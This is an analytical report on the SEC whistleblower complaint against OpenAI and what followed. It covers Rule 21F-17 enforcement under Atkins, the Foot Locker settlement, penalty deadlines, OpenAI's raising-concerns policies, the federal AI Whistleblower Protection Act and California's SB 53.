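### Eleven cases in five months, then none for sixteen

From September 2024 to January 2025, the SEC brought 11 cases over attempts to impede reports. It had brought 23 in the previous nine years.

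Seven of the 11 came on 9 September 2024, against a.k.a. Brands, Acadia Healthcare, AppFolio, IDEX, LSB Industries, Smart for Life and the credit bureau TransUnion. All were public companies whose agreements made employees waive whistleblower awards. They agreed to revise the agreements and pay more than $3 million in total, according to the law firm Proskauer. The average of roughly $430,000 is close to what BlackRock and Health Net had paid years earlier for similar waivers. The SEC evidently did not expect every employer to pay the eight-figure sums it obtained from D. E. Shaw and J.P. Morgan.

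The same month, the SEC charged the broker-dealer Nationwide Planning and two affiliated advisers, as well as the investment adviser GQG Partners. In December it included a claim under the rule in a lawsuit over an alleged scam involving historical bonds. It brought the Two Sigma case on 16 January 2025, four days before Gary Gensler left as chair.

The OpenAI complaint probably did not prompt these cases. The seven settlements came only ten weeks after the July letter, which left little time to investigate and negotiate with seven companies. The SEC was also asking Foot Locker about an award waiver in June 2024, so its staff were looking for such clauses before the letter.

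The SEC stopped bringing these cases after Gensler left. Flinn and Kornobis found in October 2025 that it had filed no new ones under the rule in the previous several months. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) described such cases as absent from all of fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024. That is slightly wrong, because the SEC brought the bond case and the Two Sigma case that year, before the change of leadership.

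### Foot Locker

On 22 May 2026 the SEC announced a settlement with Foot Locker, its first under the rule since January 2025 and the first under Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). From at least July 2020 to June 2024, about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and staff in finance and legal, signed separation agreements in return for severance pay. The agreements let them file a charge with the SEC or join an investigation, but made them give up any resulting award.

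The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) found a violation because employees had to waive possible whistleblower awards to get their severance. It states that the agency knew of no attempt to enforce the waiver and of nobody who had kept quiet because of it. Under Atkins, the SEC has therefore kept the reading it adopted in the KBR case, that restrictive wording can break the rule by itself.

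Foot Locker began removing the waiver in March 2024, before SEC staff contacted it, but it missed some templates and still had to pay. OpenAI also began changing its exit terms before the July letter. Foot Locker's case suggests that an early but incomplete correction would not necessarily protect OpenAI.

The penalty was $148,000. Debevoise calculated that this was $1,000 per agreement and called it a possible benchmark. The OpenAI whistleblowers' lawyers had asked for a fine on each agreement, but probably hoped for a higher rate. At $1,000 per agreement, if a hypothetical 1,000 people had signed unlawful OpenAI agreements, the fine would be exactly $1 million. The whistleblowers would then receive nothing, because the fine must exceed $1 million for them to qualify for an award.

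The order also does not require Foot Locker to notify the people who signed, a remedy that the SEC had required of KBR and BlueLinx and that the lawyers wanted from OpenAI. The SEC credited Foot Locker with acting promptly to comply once staff approached it but did not describe the steps it took, so the company may have sent notices on its own.

Foot Locker settled "without admitting" the findings, whereas earlier companies had settled without admitting or denying them. Four days before the order, the SEC had rescinded a 1972 policy that barred settling defendants from publicly denying its allegations. If OpenAI settled now, it could pay a fine and still tell its staff and the press that its contracts had been lawful.

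The SEC does not appear to have published any later orders under the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) includes no such case, though a list of five highlights could easily leave out a small settlement.

### Fewer cases overall

Enforcement has declined across the agency. The figures below come from WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

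| Fiscal year | Enforcement actions | Civil penalties | Whistleblower awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 583 | $2.1 billion | $255 million |
| 2025 | 456 | $7.2 billion ($1.3 billion adjusted) | $60 million |
| 2026 | 348 | $343 million | More than $158 million |

The number of actions fell by 40% in two years. The adjusted penalty figure for 2025 leaves out judgments in the long-running Stanford International Bank case and sums that the SEC treated as already satisfied. Awards often come years after the tip, so the rise in awards in 2026 does not mean that the SEC was pursuing more cases from tips.

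Cases against public companies fell most sharply. The SEC brought 56 in fiscal 2025, but 52 came before Gensler left and only two after Atkins took over, according to the law firm Cooley (2025). *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins* (Randall, 2026) reported a further 71% drop the next year, which would leave about 16 cases if measured from 56.

The agency also has fewer people to pursue complaints. It lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Nicole Creola Kelly, who headed the Office of the Whistleblower when it received the OpenAI complaint, left in early 2025, and by August 2026 the SEC had not announced a permanent successor. Hester Peirce resigned as a commissioner on 2 October 2026, leaving only Atkins and Mark Uyeda. A majority vote for a new formal order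 now requires both of them, unless one is disqualified from the matter.

### Should a preventive rule wait behind fraud?

In its results for fiscal 2025, the SEC accused its previous leadership of misusing resources "to pursue media headlines and run up numbers". It cited 95 actions, with $2.3 billion in penalties, against firms that had failed to keep records of messages. It said those cases had identified no direct harm to investors. The agency now wants to prioritize fraud, market manipulation and abuses of trust, and to charge more individuals. Fraud cases can take two years or more to develop, so on this view a temporary fall in the number of cases doesn't mean that enforcement has weakened.

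Atkins has also argued that staff who are rewarded only for bringing cases will stretch the law to bring more of them. Margaret Ryan, his first director of enforcement, said that violations without fraud were "not necessarily" on a par with fraud. Sam Waldon, the acting director after her, said that honest mistakes that a company corrects were "not the cases we are looking at".

Gerald Hodgkins, a lawyer at Covington, disputes the history behind this approach. In *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, he argues that the SEC has for decades enforced preventive requirements as well as bans on fraud, and that the new priorities have caused a drastic fall in enforcement.

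His objection is especially strong for Rule 21F-17, because a clause that deters an employee from coming forward can hide the fraud the SEC wants to prioritize. Failing to keep copies of messages can also hide evidence, but it does not discourage witnesses. The SEC's reply is stronger where a company has already removed the clause and told everyone who signed it. A case would then only punish the company and warn others, and staff could spend the time on investors who are losing money.

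The SEC still enforces preventive rules. WilmerHale points to continuing cases over the custody of client assets and other compliance duties, and Gibson Dunn noted that the Foot Locker case involved no fraud or direct harm to investors. Debevoise expects SEC staff to keep pursuing language they regard as clearly unlawful. On that basis, a waiver of whistleblower awards in OpenAI's exhibits would be the easiest violation for the SEC to pursue. A non-disparagement clause that failed to mention regulators would be a poor basis for a case, because the precedents were weaker even under Gensler.

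### How long the SEC has left

Under 28 U.S.C. 2462, the SEC has five years to start a case for a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the period begins when the violation occurs, even if the agency discovers it much later. A whistleblower's complaint does not pause this period, so the SEC must file a lawsuit or begin an administrative proceeding before the five years end.

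The table below shows the dates if the violation occurs when an employee signs. The last column uses the ten-year period Congress set in 2021 for injunctions and cease-and-desist orders, which can forbid future violations but carry no fine.

| Agreement signed | Last month for a penalty case | Last month for an order to stop |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | May 2024 | May 2029 |
| November 2021 | November 2026 | November 2031 |
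| July 2022 | July 2027 | July 2032 |
| May 2024 | May 2029 | May 2034 |

By 5 December 2026, the SEC had probably lost the chance to seek penalties over agreements signed before 5 December 2021. For some of those agreements, the chance had expired before the whistleblowers filed their complaint. Each month, another month's agreements become too old for penalties, which lowers the fine the SEC could seek and the whistleblowers' chance of an award.

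The deadlines could be later. Companies under investigation often sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the limitations period while they negotiate, and these agreements are usually private. The SEC might also argue that the violation continues after signing because a restrictive clause impedes an employee for as long as it remains in force. OpenAI would answer that signing was a single act, even if its effects lasted. The SEC would have a simpler argument if OpenAI had later threatened to enforce an old clause against someone who wanted to contact the agency, because the rule expressly prohibits such threats and each one would start a new five-year period.

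Foot Locker's settlement suggests that old agreements can still count toward a penalty. The SEC issued the order in May 2026, but its findings go back to July 2020, more than five years earlier, and the penalty equals $1,000 for each of the 148 signers. Foot Locker may have signed a tolling agreement or chosen not to raise the five-year time limit, which a company can do when it settles. OpenAI would have little reason to do either if it decided to fight.

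The penalty deadline for an agreement signed in May 2024 is May 2029, about four months after the next presidential inauguration. A new SEC chair with Gensler's priorities could still bring a case over the last agreements OpenAI signed before its reforms, but would have to act almost immediately.

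## What changed at OpenAI and in whistleblower law afterwards?

OpenAI made its best-known reform, releasing most former employees from promises not to criticize it, more than five weeks before the date on the July letter. Its later changes are less closely linked to the complaint than their timing suggests. The complaint is most clearly linked to a bill in Congress that does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

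The table shows how strong the evidence is that the complaint contributed to each change. "Stated" means someone behind the change has connected it to the complaint, even indirectly. "Timing" means almost the only evidence of a connection is the order of events. "Absent" means no known statement or timing suggests a connection.

| Date | Event | Evidence that the complaint contributed |
|---|---|---|
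| 17 May 2024 | Vox reports on OpenAI's exit agreements | |
| 23 May 2024 | OpenAI releases most former staff from non-disparagement clauses | Absent |
| 4 June 2024 | AI employees publish an open letter | |
| By 1 July 2024 | Whistleblowers file the complaint | |
| 13 July 2024 | The Washington Post publishes the July letter | |
| July 2024 | OpenAI updates documents and writes to staff again | Timing |
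| October 2024 | OpenAI publishes its policy on raising concerns | Timing |
| 15 May 2025 | Senators introduce the AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Stated, indirectly |
| 1 January 2026 | California's SB 53 takes effect | Absent |
| 12 January 2026 | OpenAI revises its policy | Absent |

### The retreat of May 2024

According to the Vox report quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI's exit agreement banned departing employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign the agreement, or later broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

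This account supports part of the complaint. The ban on mentioning the agreement resembles the secrecy the whistleblowers alleged, and the threat to equity also applied to people who had already signed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that one researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, put nearly $2 million of equity at risk by refusing to sign.

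On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from non-disparagement clauses unless these were mutual, and said it would remove the language from its exit paperwork. Jason Kwon apologized for the distress it had caused, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported.

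The whistleblowers may already have filed their complaint by then, but the SEC keeps tips confidential, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI knew of a complaint. Press coverage is enough to explain OpenAI's reversal, which came within a week of the Vox report. Sayidali and colleagues also attribute the reversal to media coverage.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They objected that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. According to Whistleblower Network News, they asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to silence people and to set up anonymous channels through which staff could reach the board and regulators. OpenAI already had an anonymous line for internal reports.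 Kwon had written that it dated from March 2024, but the company later said April.

### The policy of October 2024

In July 2024, OpenAI updated its documents to reflect its May decision and sent current and former employees another message. That message does not appear to be public, so it is unclear whether OpenAI told them about their right to contact regulators.

In October, OpenAI (2024) published a three-page policy on raising concerns. It was the first leading AI developer to publish such a policy, according to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Under the policy, OpenAI "does not prohibit anyone from electing to report concerns to" the SEC, two employment agencies, or any other government agency that enforces the law. People may also give these agencies documents and take part in their investigations.

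In January 2026, OpenAI replaced the policy with a 13-page version (OpenAI, 2026). Under the new version, staff "do not need to notify OpenAI in advance" of a report to an outside authority, and the list of authorities now includes Congress. The table compares these steps with the four alleged defects.

| Alleged defect | May 2024 announcement | October 2024 policy | January 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
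| Non-disparagement clauses with no exception for the SEC | Most clauses dropped, except mutual ones | Reports to the SEC allowed | Reports to the SEC allowed |
| Consent needed before disclosure to authorities | Not mentioned | Reports allowed, with nothing on advance notice | Reports allowed without advance notice |
| Secrecy about unlawful agreements | Not mentioned | Documents may go to agencies | Documents not expressly mentioned |
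| Award waivers | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The 2026 revision is clearer about notice but vaguer about evidence. The 2024 policy expressly allowed people to give documents to agencies. The 2026 version allows them to "report concerns", and it lists taking documents outside OpenAI's computer systems as theft "unless protected by law". An employee who wants to attach a contract or sales ledger to an SEC complaint now has to work out whether the law protects doing so.

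Neither version of the policy addresses whistleblower awards, so an employee who had signed an award waiver could read the whole policy and still believe she had given up any payment. This omission matters because the allegation about award waivers had the strongest support in the SEC's earlier orders.

Neither version states that it overrides an employment or severance agreement. AIWI warns that internal policies generally create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly do so. OpenAI's strongest public assurance about its contracts is in the statement that accompanied the 2026 revision, which says that confidentiality agreements still bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures" (OpenAI, 2026). A former employee could quote that sentence if OpenAI tried to enforce an old agreement, but it does not show that the agreement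 contained the exception when she signed it.

### Were former employees told of their rights?

In May 2024, OpenAI told former employees that their equity was safe and that most of them could criticize the company. The published parts of that message do not mention the SEC or whistleblower awards. The October policy is addressed to officers, employees and "extended workers". Former employees can read it online, but someone who left in 2022 has no particular reason to look for it.

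No public evidence shows that OpenAI sent all current and former employees the notice that the whistleblowers' lawyers had requested. OpenAI has not published its old contracts, and the SEC has not announced a fine. Of the remedies sought, OpenAI has made the most visible progress on correcting past non-disparagement clauses, which it began before the July letter.

The complaint may still have influenced the October policy. OpenAI published the policy three months after the July letter leaked, and it names the SEC, where the whistleblowers had complained. OpenAI also introduces it in almost the same words its spokesperson used when the letter leaked, saying that it protects "employees' rights to make protected disclosures". But companies commonly name the SEC in such policies, and OpenAI had told senators in July that its handbook already allowed reports to any government agency. What was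 new in October was that OpenAI published the policy, and the open letter, the Vox report and three letters from Congress had all given it reasons to do so.

Other events explain OpenAI's 2026 policy revision better than the SEC complaint does. SB 53 had taken effect 11 days before the revision, which refers staff to the law by name. AIWI had also sent OpenAI a critique of the 2024 policy, though the company replied that it was already working on a new version. AIWI found that the revision fully or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations.

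### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a federal bill to protect people who report dangers from AI, even when nobody has broken a law. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, including Brian Schatz, who had led the five senators' letter to Altman. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House.

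The text of the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. Their employer can be almost any business, whether or not its shares trade publicly. They could report:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security;
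- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

The whistleblower would need only a reasonable belief that the conduct fits one of these descriptions. They could report it to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. They could also report it to a supervisor, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or deal with the problem.

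An employer who retaliated would owe the remedies Dodd-Frank already requires, including double back pay, plus compensation for other losses. The employee would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department was slow to decide, as under Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

The bill gives employees up to six years to sue, but they may have only 90 days to take the first step, which is filing a complaint with the Department of Labor. The bill handles these complaints under the procedures of a whistleblower law for the airline industry, which sets a 90-day deadline, and does not clearly replace that deadline.

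Under the bill, no contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force the dispute into private arbitration first. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that OpenAI's promise not to enforce its clauses left every AI company free to propose similar ones. The bill would give an employee a clear federal defense if a company tried to enforce such a clause.

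### Which gaps the bill would close

In the earlier example, an engineer's employer gave investors a false figure for dangerous responses. If the company is private and she tells only her manager, she currently has no federal retaliation claim. The bill would give her one, because fraud about a model's safety is a violation of federal law connected with AI.

The bill would help her colleague even more. He knows the model can assist with a biological weapon but has found no false statement to investors. Under the bill, he could report the danger itself to a federal agency or his manager. Congress already protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", so courts would have decades of decisions to draw on.

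Neither engineer could safely go to a newspaper. The bill would not protect disclosures to outside safety organizations either, so it would not have covered anything that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 may have told such a group. It also creates no awards, so someone who reported only a danger would receive no money.

### Objections to the bill

Most of the published criticism comes from people who want a stronger bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond". Under that wording, the second engineer would have to show reasonable grounds for believing both that the model was dangerous and that the company had handled the danger badly. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so his employer could point to almost any measure, such as a filter that users easily bypass, and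 argue that his report was not protected.

Sayidali and colleagues also worry that a court might count only salary, not equity, as back pay. Self-reported figures put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. Without the equity, an engineer who lost a year's work would receive roughly $480,000 to $620,000 after doubling. That is about what she would have earned, so the double payment would hardly punish the company. The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which a judge might apply to a canceled stake or exclusion from a share sale. Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to state explicitly that it covers both.

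The objection closest to the OpenAI complaint is that the bill would make a restrictive contract unenforceable without forbidding a company to impose it. On this point the bill is weaker than SEC Rule 21F-17, which OpenAI allegedly broke. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, found that sweeping NDAs deter reports even when no court would enforce them. Gitau and colleagues propose a ban modeled on the SEC rule, along with fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation of the Act.

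OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have lobbied against laws with whistleblower provisions, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information. That worry is reasonable for a law that protects disclosures to anyone, but it applies less to this bill, which protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. As of mid-2025, Bullock and Arnold had seen no substantial industry opposition to the bill.

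### Where the bill stands

The bill went to the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. A year later the committee had taken no recorded action, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

In June 2026, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Cooper and Burke (2026) reported in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed its version, while in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that separate Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by late September.

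If Congress does not pass the whistleblower bill before its session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest AI models. Its main whistleblower protections cover employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This includes a safety tester, but probably not a salesperson who sees the test results.

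These employees may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic" risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Employees may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

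The second engineer would therefore be protected today if he works on safety in California, because a biological weapon could easily pass the threshold. Bullock and Arnold describe a harder case, a model that could carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage and crippling vital infrastructure. Unless the attacks also threatened many lives, that danger might be too small for SB 53, but it could still be "substantial and specific" under the federal bill. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* favors the federal bill for this reason and because it covers more people. California legislators also narrowed eligibility in late amendments, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

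On contracts, however, SB 53 goes further than the federal bill. It forbids a developer to adopt, enforce or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. Rule 21F-17 is similar but bars actions that "impede" reporting, and the SEC treats even an unenforced clause as such an action. Under SB 53, a company could argue that an unenforced clause does not "prevent" anyone from reporting.

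Developers must also remind covered employees of their rights every year. The largest ones must run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to people who use it. AIWI noted that OpenAI's revised policy does not expressly promise the annual notice or the monthly updates, though the company may provide them in practice.

There is no known evidence that the complaint contributed to SB 53. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had already put whistleblower protections in SB 1047, an AI bill that the state senate passed in May 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, and Wiener included whistleblower protections again in SB 53.

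Congress could still override the California law. In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts in 2024, released a draft that would block state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Its effect on SB 53's employee protections would depend on the final wording.

### Other laws that limit restrictive agreements

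California restricted such agreements long before the complaint. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code forbids employers from adopting rules or policies that prevent staff from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. Since 2022, the state has also required non-disparagement clauses in many separation agreements to include an exception for unlawful acts in the workplace. A lifelong ban on criticism without that exception would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. These laws cover private companies, but they do not protect someone who reports a danger that involves no violation of law.

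Stephen Kohn, the whistleblowers' lawyer, argued in June 2024 that state courts could fill this gap. He said employees in about 45 states can challenge a dismissal that violates public policy, and that this should protect an AI developer with a valid concern about a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold doubt that an employee in that position would have any legal recourse. Even if Kohn is right, an employee would find out whether they were protected only after being fired and going to court.

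The European Union's AI Act applies the EU's existing whistleblower rules to reports of violations of the Act. Those rules void contract terms that waive their protections and, unlike American law, sometimes protect people who go to the press. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, before Vox published its report, so the complaint did not influence it.

### Did the complaint lead to Grassley's bill?

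When Senator Grassley's office announced the bill, it cited as background his 2024 letter to Altman about the alleged use of "illegally restrictive NDAs". Grassley wrote to Altman less than three weeks after the July letter leaked, and his questions closely followed the complaint. This is the best evidence that the complaint influenced any new proposal, though the link is indirect because the office cited Grassley's letter rather than the complaint.

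Bullock and Arnold instead trace the bill to the controversy over OpenAI's exit paperwork, which began with the Vox report, and do not mention the SEC. In a release from Senator Coons's office (2025), the head of an advocacy group argued for the bill without relying on the OpenAI case, saying that AI employees have firsthand knowledge of practices that could endanger the public.

The bill also matches the open letter more closely than it matches the complaint. Its main new protection covers warnings about dangers that are not illegal, which the 13 employees had asked for. The whistleblowers' lawyers wanted fines for restrictive contracts and payments for people who report them, and the bill provides neither. Its ban on waivers addresses restrictive contracts, but the Vox report and the open letter had already drawn attention to those.

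Press coverage of the complaint competed with other stories about OpenAI. In their July 2024 letter, the five senators listed five news articles as grounds for concern, only one of which was about the complaint (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024).

Grassley might have acted anyway. He helped write the whistleblower provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act more than 20 years earlier, and Congress has often passed such laws one industry at a time. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, the firm behind the complaint, has since campaigned for his bill in *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections* and elsewhere. The National Whistleblower Center, which Kohn chairs, was among 22 groups that urged the Senate committee to support the bill. Given the firm's long record on whistleblower protection, it would probably have campaigned for the bill even if nobody from OpenAI had hired it.
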